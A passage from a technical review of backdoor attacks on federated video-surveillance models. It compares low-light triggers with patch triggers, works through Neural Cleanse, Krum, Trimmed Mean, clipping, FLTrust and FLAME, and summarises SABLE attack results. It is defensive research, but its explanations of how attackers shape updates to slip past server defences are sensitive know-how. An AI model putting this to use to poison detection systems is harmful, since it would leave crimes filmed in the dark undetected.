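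For a patch, q is zero, because an ordinary test set contains no patches. In this formula, even a patch that works every time therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, though training it in can still harm the model slightly. In four experiments by Wang and colleagues, white squares succeeded at least 97% of the time, and accuracy was 0.3 to 2.6 points lower than in clean models. Their attacker controlled all of the training, so a federated attacker might do worse. Even so, a low-light trigger is at a disadvantage, because the test set already contains inputs that set it off. Anyone who reports accuracy separately for dark footage could see the drop.

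The loss would be harder to notice on real surveillance footage than on a balanced test set. If one clip in 1,000 showed a crime and one in five of those clips were dark, the same attack would lower overall accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But accuracy is a poor measure on such footage, since a model that labelled every clip normal would score 99.9%.

### Reconstructing the trigger

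Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in a trained model without knowing the trigger. It assumes that adding a small patch is enough to make a backdoored model give any picture the attacker's label, while making the model give every picture some other label usually takes a much larger change.

For each label y, the method searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign y to almost every picture. The change consists of a pattern Δ of coloured pixels and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture x:

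x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|.

The first term is the model's error when y is treated as the correct label. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the change. The method adjusts the weight λ so that the model assigns label y to more than 99% of pictures.

Neural Cleanse then checks whether one label needs an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for five labels have sizes 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, and the sizes differ from it by 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10. The median of these differences is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, a standard correction, and divides each label's difference by the result. The first label scores 80/14.8, or 5.4. If a mask is smaller than the median, a score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, which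 all scored above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2.

The method's mask can represent uniform dimming. With a black pattern and a mask of 0.5 everywhere, x′ is the original picture at half brightness. But on a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, this mask has a size of 512. In tests on traffic-sign pictures with those dimensions, Wang and colleagues could not detect white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels, which have a size of 196. Dimming would therefore look like the large changes that might be needed to produce any label.

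Dropping the size penalty wouldn't solve this, because the search could then cover every picture with an example of the label it was testing. Something similar can happen even with the penalty. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse reconstructed a near-perfect "trigger" for a label that nobody had attacked. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

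Real scene conditions are even harder for the search to find, because it applies the same mask and pattern to every picture. No single pattern can add a crowd to many different streets while keeping each robbery visible. Wang and colleagues did not design the method for such cases. They define a backdoor by a trigger that someone adds to an input, and they classify simple mislabelling as a different attack.

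Results for object triggers also suggest that Neural Cleanse depends on artificial patterns. In the face-recognition tests, it detected 60% of models with a dot-sticker backdoor, 30% with white tape, 10% with sunglasses, and none with a bandana or either tattoo. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, it identified the attacker's label in 16% of models. Trigger size can't be the only reason it missed backdoors, since the tattoos were small. Real objects also change position and appearance from one photograph to the next, which a fixed pattern cannot reproduce.

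### Models with only two labels

Neural Cleanse's comparison between labels cannot work in STAIN-FL, where the only labels are "normal" and "anomalous". Two mask sizes are always equally far from their median, so both labels score 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are, and neither can reach the threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse would therefore miss both a white square and low light in this model.

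*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) proposes a test that treats each label separately. The test takes one picture, finds the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, and applies the same change to other pictures with that label. In a clean model, the change usually works only on the picture it came from. In a backdoored model, the smallest change may be the trigger itself, which works on most pictures. The test reports a backdoor if the changes work on the other pictures more than half the time on average.

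A search for the smallest change that fools a two-label model can detect a patch, but probably not low light. Darkening alters every pixel, and a much smaller change tailored to one picture will often fool the model, so the search would find that change first. In STAIN-FL, a search on the shared model alone would also return altered I3D features instead of an altered video.

### Searches with fewer restrictions

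The small-mask test is still in use. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) tests its attack against a version of Neural Cleanse that treats the labels with the smallest masks as the most suspicious.

*InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It claims that its mask and pattern can represent triggers spread across the picture and "even global transformations". The half-brightness example shows that this is possible for uniform dimming, but it is less plausible for nightfall, which adds headlights and shadows in different places in every scene.

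*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* searches for triggers without assuming a fixed form. It looks for any change to an input that moves the model's internal representation into a "backdoor region", where triggered inputs receive the attacker's label. This search could in principle identify darkness as a trigger. With only two labels, however, genuinely normal videos may lie in or near the same region, so the search might instead find changes that remove the burglary from the video.

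### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that these difficulties are unavoidable. Statistical methods can detect planted data if someone knows how honest data should be distributed, for example along a bell curve, but nobody has such a description of photographs. Their examples of hats and tennis balls show that both planted and honest features can act as triggers. Without a further assumption, a method has no basis for removing the attacker's hats while keeping everyone else's.

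The paper supports this with examples rather than a formal proof. If an attacker and an honest person could have produced the same dataset, a method that sees only the dataset cannot distinguish between them. For example, an honest agency's annotators might label crimes in low light as normal because they couldn't make them out. Training on that data would produce the same fault as an attack that uses low light as a trigger.

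Inspecting such a dataset could not show whether anyone intended harm. It could still reveal incorrect labels, because a viewer can recognize a burglary in a video however it is labeled. Inspection is therefore more promising for surveillance data than for the hat experiment, in which every label was correct.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions behind existing defences. Low light would probably satisfy some of them better than others:

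| Assumption | Would it hold for low light? |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the model | Doubtful, since honest dark footage may look similar |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | No |
| Training on poisoned examples does not help on clean ones | Probably, since the false labels contradict correctly labelled dark crimes |
| Honest data contain more examples of each useful feature than the attacker can poison | Depends on how much dark footage the honest agencies have |

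Their own method makes a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) measure how strongly models favour the attacker's label on triggered examples when k such examples are in the training data. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor raises g from a low value to a high one, so s must be large somewhere in between. One argument is that if another feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first.

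A low-light trigger stands out less than a patch because the model already makes more errors in low light before the attack, and the attack succeeds less often. Suppose an attacker mislabels 48 videos. If the error rate on crimes filmed in low light rises from 20% to 57%, each mislabeled video adds an average of 0.8 percentage points. If a patch raised the error rate from 5% to 97%, each video would add 1.9 points.

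To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, usually on random halves of the data. They estimated how each training image affected the predictions for every other image, then searched for groups of images that reinforced one another. Removing the most suspicious 10% of images (20% in one case) and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from as low as 11% to at least 83% in all eight cases. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

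In one case the backdoor was so strong that half of the poisoned images were enough, and adding more had no measurable effect. The trigger therefore appeared to have no strength until Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned. A real defender would not know this, and a federated server could not run the method without access to the clients' training data.

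### Comparing the triggers directly

A fair test of whether low light attracts less suspicion than a patch would change only the trigger and keep the same clients, number of false labels, method of editing the update and detector. Kaur and colleagues tested neither a patch nor a detector. Wenger and colleagues report low detection rates for object triggers in centralised training, while Wang and colleagues report high rates for patches with different models and data, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the trigger.

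Herath and colleagues argue that servers in federated learning can isolate patch attacks more easily by comparing clients' updates. But the baseline they describe for their sunglasses attack uses a simpler training method, without their measures for keeping the malicious update close to the shared model. Any difference between the two attacks could come from the training method, so it doesn't show how much the natural trigger contributes.

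## How do servers try to stop poisoned updates?

A server with access to each client's individual update can compare the updates before combining them, and discard or shrink any that look wrong. Most defences of this kind examine only the numbers in an update, not the footage used to produce them. They therefore test for a backdoor triggered by low light in the same way as one triggered by a coloured square, and the natural trigger helps the attacker evade these defences only if it makes the malicious update look more like the honest ones.

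### Krum and Trimmed Mean

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single client that knows the other updates can force any weighted average to any value. The client cancels the other updates' contribution and scales up its own to make up for its weight in the average. Model replacement approximates this attack for an attacker who cannot see the other updates.

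Their alternative, Krum, uses only one client's update in each round. Suppose that at most f of n clients are malicious. For each update Vᵢ, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances:

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

The server uses the update with the lowest score as the round's entire change to the model. When scoring an update, it ignores the updates farthest from it, because attackers could otherwise cooperate to get one of theirs chosen. Suppose three honest clients send 1, 3 and 6, and one attacker sends 100. A second attacker can then send 27.5, which is the average of all five values and so has the smallest total squared distance to the others.

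In Trimmed Mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately, drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed how well this works when some clients send arbitrary values.

In an invented example, five clients change one parameter by the amounts in the table, which are in thousandths. Clients A to D are honest, though D has unusual data. E is malicious and sends either a crude update of −30 or a restrained one of +2. With n = 5 and f = 1, Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours.

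| Client | Update | Krum score if E sends −30 | Krum score if E sends +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 29 | 5 |
| B | +3 | 13 | 5 |
| C | +6 | 34 | 25 |
| D | +12 | 117 | 117 |
| E | −30 or +2 | 2,050 | 2 |

Both rules reject the crude attacker's update. Krum chooses B's +3, while Trimmed Mean drops −30 and +12 and averages the rest to get 3.3, compared with −1.6 for an ordinary unweighted average. Neither rule rejects the restrained attacker's update. Krum chooses E's update, and Trimmed Mean drops A and D but keeps E, for an average of 3.7.

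A value of +2 does little harm to one parameter because it lies between honest values. But a real update has millions of parameters, and many small shifts could add up to a backdoor. Krum is riskier because the server applies the chosen update without averaging it with honest ones. Trimmed Mean keeps every parameter's change within the range of the honest values, as long as the server drops at least as many values from each end as there are attackers.

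Blanchard and colleagues also describe a version of Krum, usually called MultiKrum, that discards less of the clients' work. The server chooses one update, removes it from the list, repeats this until it has m updates, and averages them. The guarantee then requires more clients, at least eight when there is one attacker and m = 3.

### How differences between honest clients help an attacker

Krum's guarantee assumes that honest clients draw their data independently from the same distribution, so their updates differ only by chance. These differences must also be small. With five clients and one attacker, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about 24% of the gradient's length.

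Federated learning breaks the first assumption by design, and the second becomes harder to meet as training goes on. Suppose honest updates share a common part of length μ, and each also has its own deviation of length s. In a model with millions of parameters, unrelated deviations are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2s². An attacker that sends no deviation of its own, only a backdoor change of length b at right angles to everything else, can leave out the common part too. Its squared distance from each honest update is then about μ² + b² + s². Krum prefers the attacker whenever

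μ² + b² < s².

If μ = 4 and s = 3, no backdoor meets this condition, but if non-IID data raises s to 10, any backdoor change shorter than about 9.2 meets it. Larger backdoor changes can also meet it late in training, when the common part shrinks. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit the differences between honest updates when the gradient is small.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack easier. In a test with 1,000 clients in one round, honest updates were widely scattered, and the attacker submitted a backdoored model close to the current shared one for every client it controlled. Krum was very likely to choose the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of clients. Because Krum doesn't average updates, the attacker didn't need to scale up its own. The researchers consider MultiKrum similarly vulnerable.

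The test used trigger sentences in a word-prediction model, but similar behaviour appears with images in smaller federations. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports that, with ten clients, Krum chose the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 rounds. That attack aimed to change the label of a single picture, so the result does not show how well a backdoor would generalise to new inputs.

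An attacker can train for restraint directly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a penalty to the attacker's training objective:

L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

The first term measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor examples. The second measures how unusual the model is according to the server's detector, and α sets the balance between them. The attacker needs to know or guess which detector the server uses, but the method works with any kind of trigger. Nguyen and colleagues argue more broadly that most defences target known attacks, and that an attacker who knows about a defence can get around it.

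The choice of trigger affects Krum's filtering only by changing how much the backdoor must alter the model. Low light could reduce that change if the model already represents darkness. But the change could be larger if honest clients train on correctly labelled examples of crimes in the dark, just as common trigger words required larger updates in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests. A common scene condition could therefore make a malicious update easier to filter than a patch would.

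### Filtering out honest clients

In the example, both rules leave out D's +12 whether or not the attacker is crude. But D might be the only agency that films mostly at night. If the server repeatedly discards its contribution, the shared model learns less about crimes in the dark, and the baseline error rises. The defence could cause some of the same errors that an attacker using a low-light trigger wants.

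Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum for a different setting, in which one organisation spreads a training job across many machines. They list biased distribution of data among machines as a possible cause of the failures Krum should tolerate, but a federation exists partly to learn from such differences in data.

Trimmed Mean also has difficulty with non-IID data. Yin and colleagues show that if all clients sample from one distribution, the error attackers cause shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per client, so four times as much data halves it. More data brings honest updates closer together because each client estimates the same thing more precisely. This doesn't hold when the data is non-IID. A road agency that collects more footage gets a better estimate of what road footage looks like, but its update doesn't move closer to that of an agency guarding shops.

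These defenses can lower accuracy substantially even without an attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word-prediction model with a median instead of an average, which is close to an extreme form of Trimmed Mean. Its accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2%, a loss of about a sixth. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues likewise conclude that non-IID data undermines robust aggregation. A server can loosen its filter to keep more of the unusual honest clients, but this also makes it easier for a restrained attacker's updates to pass.

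### Four clients, one attacker

STAIN-FL has too few clients for Krum's guarantee, which requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers. With one attacker, the guarantee requires at least five clients, but Kaur and colleagues use four. The bound in the proof divides by n − 2f − 2, which is zero in this case.

The calculation still runs, but it scores each update against only 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 neighbour. The two updates closest to each other therefore always share the lowest score, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of the client with the smaller identification number. If the attacker's update is closer to one honest agency's update than any two honest updates are to each other, it becomes the next change to the model whenever the attacker has the smaller number of the two.

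A missing guarantee does not prove that Krum must fail with four clients, and Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their requirement was stricter than necessary. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly altered version that discards one fewer distant update when it computes each score. Its guarantee covers four clients with one attacker. The squared distance between the chosen update and the honest average is then at most

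6 × (1 + f / (n − 2f)) = 6 × (1 + 1/2) = 9

times the honest updates' own average squared distance from that average. If honest updates typically lie 10 units from their average, Krum could choose one 30 units away. The guarantee is therefore weak when the agencies' data differ a lot.

Trimmed Mean needs only an honest majority. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) gives an error bound for it that also depends on the spread of honest updates. With four clients and one attacker, the squared error is at most 1.5 times the largest squared distance between an honest update and the honest average. If every honest update is within 10 units of that average, the result is at most about 12 units from it.

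With four clients, Trimmed Mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the middle two. If the attacker's value is one of those two, though, it counts for half of that parameter's change. Trimmed Mean also ignores how many examples each client holds, so the largest agency loses the 38% weight it has under FedAvg. Nguyen and colleagues point out that under FedAvg a compromised client could lie about its number of examples to gain influence.

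STAIN-FL's mask could work against the attacker under Trimmed Mean. For example, if three honest clients change a parameter kept by the mask by −0.1, 0 and +0.1, and the attacker changes it by −4.5, Trimmed Mean drops the lowest and highest values and returns the average of the other two, −0.05. Honest clients agree most closely on the parameters that protect a backdoor from later training, so Trimmed Mean limits the attacker most on those parameters. Kaur and colleagues did not test this combination.

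### Clipping and noise

Norm clipping limits the length of each update without comparing it with the others. If an update Δ is longer than a limit M, the server shrinks it to length M and keeps its direction:

Δ′ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

If the server sets the maximum update length M to 3, it halves an update of length 6 and leaves one of length 2 unchanged. The server can then add a little random noise to every parameter to blur small changes. Both steps come from differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one participant. A defence against backdoors may use much less noise than privacy requires.

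Clipping relies on a backdoor needing a longer update than honest training does. This is reasonable for model replacement, which multiplies the update by a large number. Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Their attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones, so the trigger was a person's handwriting, which is a natural attribute of the image but not a scene condition. One of the 30 clients in each round was malicious. The attacker knew the clipping limit and trained the malicious update to fit within it.

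In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding noise to the clipped updates helped.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reproduced the experiment. Without a defence, the attack success rate reached about 88% after 300 rounds. A clipping limit of 5 with added noise reduced it to 16%, with little effect on clean accuracy. Clipping was less effective on text. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. On a collection of tweets, a limit of 15 reduced success to about 43%, and adding noise lowered it to 35%.

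Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that these defenses reduced accuracy more on text. With 1,000 clients per round, the attack on their word-prediction model remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 5% of them. Five of the ten trigger sentences needed updates longer than the clipping limit of 15, so clipping stopped their backdoors more easily. Backdoors for the other five still succeeded 25% of the time with ten times the noise used in the clipping test. Limits low enough and noise strong enough to stop the attack greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

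The two groups reached different conclusions, but they also used different tasks and different numbers of attackers per round. On the digit task, a limit on update length that stopped the attack left most honest updates unchanged. Where honest updates are longer or more varied, a server must either clip many of them or set a higher limit, which also lets the attacker send longer updates.

STAIN-FL's updates might not exceed the clipping limit. If its mask keeps the quarter of the parameters that changed least in the attacker's own update, those parameters account for at most a quarter of the update's squared length, so the masked update is at most half as long as the original. Multiplying it by 1.5 makes it at most 75% as long. Clipping would then do little unless the doubled learning rate had made the original unusually long. Noise might do more, since it weakened Zhang and colleagues' masked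 backdoors proportionally more than their unmasked ones.

Clipping has a practical advantage over Krum and Trimmed Mean, which compare clients' individual updates and so can't be used when secure aggregation hides them. Krum also turns one client's update into the next shared model, from which others might partly reconstruct that client's data. For clipping, Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could prove cryptographically that their hidden updates are within the limit, though doing this efficiently was still an open problem when they wrote.

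### Comparing updates with trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue in *FLTrust* that comparing clients with one another is not enough, because the server has no basis for trusting any of them. Their server collects its own small dataset of examples known to be correctly labelled (about 100 can be enough) and trains on it in every round to produce a reference update, g₀.

Each client's update gᵢ then receives a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. An update in the same direction as g₀ scores 1, and one at a right angle scores 0. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by trust:

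g = Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

Rescaling removes any benefit from sending a very long update. It also enlarges short updates, on the assumption that they are more likely to come from honest clients.

This defence can miss a backdoor that the trusted data don't cover. Suppose a model has two parameters, one for recognising crimes in general and one for recognising them in the dark. If the server's examples include no crimes in the dark, its own update g₀ might be (1, 0). An honest client that sends (2, 2) scores 0.71. An attacker that sends (4, −3) scores 0.80 because its update is closer in direction to g₀, even though it makes the model worse in the dark. After rescaling and averaging, the change to the second parameter is almost zero, so the attacker has cancelled the honest client's improvement to recognition in the dark.

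If the trusted data include dark crimes and g₀ points along (1, 1), the honest client scores 1 and the attacker only 0.14. A natural trigger could be a disadvantage for the attacker, because a server can collect dark footage without knowing of an attack but cannot include an artificial pattern that only the attacker knows. Whoever assembles the trusted data still has to think of the condition, and 100 videos cannot cover every combination of crime, lighting and setting.

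FLTrust might also give STAIN-FL's masked update little weight. An update confined to certain parameters can match g₀ only on those parameters. If they account for 4% of g₀'s squared length, the update's cosine similarity with g₀ cannot exceed √0.04, or 0.2. This helps less if honest clients also score low, which may happen if their footage differs from the server's.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets against several attacks, including a backdoor attack with scaled updates and triggers embedded in the inputs. They report that it withstood the attacks as long as the trusted data did not differ too much from the clients' data. Their best-known result, that a model stayed accurate with up to 60% malicious clients, comes from attacks designed to damage overall performance, so it is weak evidence that FLTrust stops backdoors. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes that the clients'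 data and the trusted data come from the same distribution.

### Clusters and behaviour

*FLAME* (2021) combines clustering with clipping and noise. The server joins the closest updates into progressively larger groups. It keeps the most evenly packed group that contains more than half of the clients and treats updates outside that group as suspicious.

This method assumes that most clients are honest and that honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble malicious ones. In the five-update example, it joins the crude attacker's −30 to the others last, so a smaller majority group can exclude it. Every majority group it forms includes the restrained attacker's +2, because that update lies between A and B. With four agencies, a majority means at least three. If one honest agency has very unusual footage, the three most similar updates may come from the attacker and the other two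 honest agencies. The server would then exclude the honest agency with unusual footage and have to rely on clipping and noise to limit the attacker's damage.

DeepSight looks for signs of a backdoor in how the clients' models behave, not only in the distances between their updates. According to *Venomancer* (2024), which presents an attack and tests it against DeepSight, the defense feeds random samples to the models and examines the activations of their output layers. The paper's tests used 20,000 samples for each of three random seeds.

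A server can test a client's model on random samples to detect whether it favours one label in general. This test is less suited to finding a fault that appears only on realistic footage of crimes in the dark. In STAIN-FL, a random sample would be a list of 1,024 random numbers, which is unlikely to resemble the features of any real video. An honest agency with few crimes in its data might also train a model that favours "normal", so that bias alone would not distinguish it from an attacker.

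FilterFL, a defence from 2025, tries to extract what an update adds to the model and filter out the harmful part. This is closer to what a server needs, because it examines what the model has learned and not just how far its parameters moved. With a low-light backdoor, however, the model learns to treat dark footage as normal. The server would have to recognise this as harmful, even though an honest agency whose night cameras record almost nothing but empty streets could teach the model something very similar.

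## Which defences have natural triggers got past?

In simulations, backdoors triggered by sunglasses or a small hat have got past several defences, including Trimmed Mean, MultiKrum and FilterFL. These triggers are objects, and no published experiment appears to test a contextual trigger, such as low light, against a server that tries to stop malicious updates. Results for object triggers vary a lot. When two groups tested the same sunglasses attack under plain averaging, one measured a success rate of 81% and the other 4%.

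### Sunglasses and a blue cap

Herath and colleagues, who used software to put sunglasses on people in photographs, call their attack SABLE. Its malicious clients train on pairs of images, each made up of a clean original and a copy with the trigger. They minimise

L = L_class + λ₁ · L_sep + λ₂ · L_reg,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms.

L_class measures classification errors. It is low when the model labels clean images correctly and gives triggered ones the attacker's label.

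L_sep keeps the two images in a pair apart inside the network:

L_sep = max(0, δ − ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²)

Here x is the clean image, x′ is its triggered copy, and φ gives the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final decision. If the margin δ is 4, the penalty is 3 when the squared distance between the two lists is 1, and zero when it is 4 or more. The images in a pair differ only in the sunglasses, so pushing their lists apart teaches the network to represent the sunglasses rather than the face or the background.

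L_reg is the average squared difference between the malicious client's parameters and the shared model's. It resembles the FedProx penalty, but the attacker uses it to make the malicious update look like an honest client's.

Herath and colleagues simulated eight clients, two of them malicious, with non-IID data. In one task, the model classified celebrities' hair as black, blond, brown or grey in photographs from the CelebA dataset. Each client had 1,000 photographs, and each malicious client also had copies of 300 of its own, edited to add sunglasses and labelled "black hair". In the other task, the model classified German traffic signs. Each malicious client had 100 pictures of stop signs with a small blue cap above the sign, labelled as a different sign.

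The baseline was a plain attack that used the same triggers and false labels but left out L_sep and L_reg. Neither attack relied on scaling up its update by a large factor. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are standard image networks.

| Aggregation rule | Hair, ResNet-18: plain | SABLE | Hair, VGG-16: plain | SABLE | Signs, VGG-16: plain | SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
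| FedAvg | 77.2 | 81.3 | 91.6 | 91.7 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed Mean | 80.0 | 86.5 | 84.7 | 83.6 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| MultiKrum | 52.1 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 94.5 | 63.4 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 | 59.8 | 70.3 | 80.2 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 | 87.8 | 57.6 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

SABLE's success rate never fell below 59.8%. FLAME did best against it on hair colour with ResNet-18, but had almost no effect on the traffic-sign backdoor.

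SABLE sometimes made the model noticeably worse on clean images. With ResNet-18 and MultiKrum, clean accuracy was 79.5% under SABLE, compared with 89.9% under the plain attack and 87.5% when the six honest clients trained alone. The eight-point loss relative to the honest-only model would exceed the 5% limit that Kaur and colleagues set for a stealthy attack. Under the other four rules, SABLE left ResNet-18 between 0.4 and 3.3 points below the honest-only model.

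Even without an attack, honest clients reached only 78.9% accuracy on traffic signs with FilterFL, compared with 96.8% with FedAvg. When there was an attack, the backdoor still worked 90% of the time against FilterFL.

### How much does the trigger contribute?

The plain attack used the same natural triggers as SABLE, but the defences often weakened it. Compared with FedAvg, they cut its success by more than ten points in seven of the twelve combinations of defence and task, and cut SABLE's by that much in only three. The difference must come from how SABLE shapes the update, since the two attacks shared everything else. Herath and colleagues agree that natural triggers alone do not reliably get past defences.

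They also conclude that tests using only patch triggers can make defences look better than they are. Their tables cannot support this conclusion because they include no patch trigger. An attacker could train a patch backdoor with the same objective, and the paired images would be easier to make. If that attack succeeded 84.5% of the time under MultiKrum, as the sunglasses attack did, sunglasses would have no advantage over a patch against that defence.

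MultiKrum seems to have helped SABLE in some cases. Herath and colleagues varied the number of attackers among ten clients. When there were few attackers, SABLE succeeded most often under MultiKrum, followed by FedAvg and then Trimmed Mean. With four attackers, it succeeded 100% of the time under all three rules. MultiKrum probably helped because L_reg shortens the malicious updates. When honest clients' data differ widely, Krum's distance score favours short updates, so the server may have kept the malicious ones and discarded honest ones. This would also explain the loss of clean accuracy, but the published results do not show which updates the server kept.

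Both the training and test images came from editing software, so the experiment does not show that real sunglasses would set off the backdoor. It is plausible that they would, because models trained on inserted sunglasses responded to real ones in the centralised tests by Wenger and colleagues.

SABLE would be harder to build around a scene condition because it needs two versions of an image that differ only in the trigger. For low light, the attacker would have to make the second version with software, which only roughly imitates real darkness.

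### A pixel pattern and a striped background

*Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) comes closest to testing a natural scene trigger. It introduces a defence called MESAS, which checks six statistics of each update, such as its length and its largest single change. The paper reuses the semantic backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, with cars in front of a striped background, and tests it against the same defences as a pixel pattern.

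The simulation had 20 clients, nine of them malicious, and split CIFAR-10 evenly so that every client had the same kind of data. Before the attack, the shared model gave the attacker's label to 1.9% of images with the pixel pattern and to none with the striped background. The table gives the attack success rates afterwards.

| Server's rule | Pixel pattern | Striped background |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 42.9% | 60% |
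| Trimmed Mean | 44.1% | 60% |
| Median | 44.6% | 0% |
| Krum | 83.5% | 80% |
| MultiKrum | 83.1% | 100% |
| Clipping | 42.8% | 60% |
| Clipping and noise | 60.7% | 0% |
| FLAME | 79.2% | 60% |
| FLTrust | 23.1% | 0% |
| MESAS | 1.9% | 0% |

The natural trigger showed no general advantage over the pixel pattern here. It did better under MultiKrum, but the median, clipping with noise, and FLTrust all removed its backdoor while leaving some of the pixel backdoor in place.

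Even these differences may be due to chance. Every rate for the striped background is a multiple of 20%, which suggests the test used as few as five pictures. With five pictures, a backdoor that works 30% of the time would fail on all of them about one time in six. The gap between 43% and 60% without a defence is equally weak evidence that the striped background is the better trigger.

The large number of attackers also puts some defences at a disadvantage. With nine attackers, Krum's guarantee requires more than 2 × 9 + 2 = 20 clients, and the simulation had exactly 20, so the guarantee did not apply. FLAME keeps a group that contains more than half of the clients, or at least 11 here. Only 11 clients were honest, so FLAME could exclude every attacker only by keeping every honest client. If one honest client were unusual enough to be left out, the group would have to include an attacker.

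This may help explain why published results for FLAME conflict. *FLAME* reports that the defence cut the success rate of an edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 from 42.8% to 4.0%, while accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%. In the MESAS experiments, an edge-case backdoor succeeded 6.6% of the time without a defence and 18.9% with FLAME. Edge-case images are natural inputs, so someone who read only one of these results would reach a different conclusion about whether FLAME stops natural triggers than someone who read only the other.

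Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier found that, with no defence in place, model replacement worked about as well with a pixel pattern as with natural car features. The pixel pattern needed far more clean training data, 20,000 images, because the model otherwise labelled most pictures "bird".

They also tested the car backdoors against two simple checks that a server might make. The first looks at the length of updates, and one or two attackers got past it by training with a much lower learning rate, so that their updates no longer stood out. The second rejects clients whose models have unusually low accuracy. It failed because honest clients with unbalanced data often submitted poor models too. In 100 rounds of training, 28 of the 100 clients submitted a model with only 10% accuracy at least once. Both weaknesses come from the variation among honest updates, so neither depends on a natural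 trigger.

*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) takes the opposite view to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and calls pattern backdoors "strictly more powerful than semantic backdoors" in federated learning because they work without a scaled-up update. But the paper uses "semantic" for an attack that relabels images of a whole class, with no further condition. That attack conflicts with all of the honest clients' training data for the class, while a low-light attack conflicts only with their data from dark scenes. The claim therefore doesn't establish how a low-light attack would compare with a patch.

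### Matching the trigger's colour to the label

A backdoor may be easier to learn if its trigger already resembles the attacker's target class. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested this in *Color Matters* by changing only the trigger's colour. They used the hair-colour task with ten clients, two of them malicious, and edited black or white masks and sunglasses onto the same photographs. One attack made the model mistake black hair for blond, and the other did the reverse.

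The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last two columns come from runs that combined SABLE with a server using MultiKrum.

| Object | Attacker's label | Black object, no defence | White object, no defence | Black object, MultiKrum | White object, MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Blond | 84.7 | 91.7 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Mask | Black | 99.9 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Sunglasses | Blond | 87.9 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
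| Sunglasses | Black | 96.6 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 94.9 |

The matching colour did better in all eight comparisons. If colour had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen one time in 256. Herath and colleagues put the gain at roughly 3 to 7 points, though the gaps in the table range from 2.8 to 14.3. The largest gap is unreliable because the black mask's success rate had a standard deviation of 35 points.

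One possible explanation is that the gain has nothing to do with the backdoor. An unattacked model might already mistake some black-haired people in white masks for blond. But this baseline error would have to be very high to explain the results. Suppose the backdoor works on 84.7% of the photographs that an honest model would get right, as it did with the black mask. To reach 91.7% with the white mask, the honest model would have to get 46% of the photographs wrong by itself:

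0.46 + 0.54 × 0.847 = 0.917

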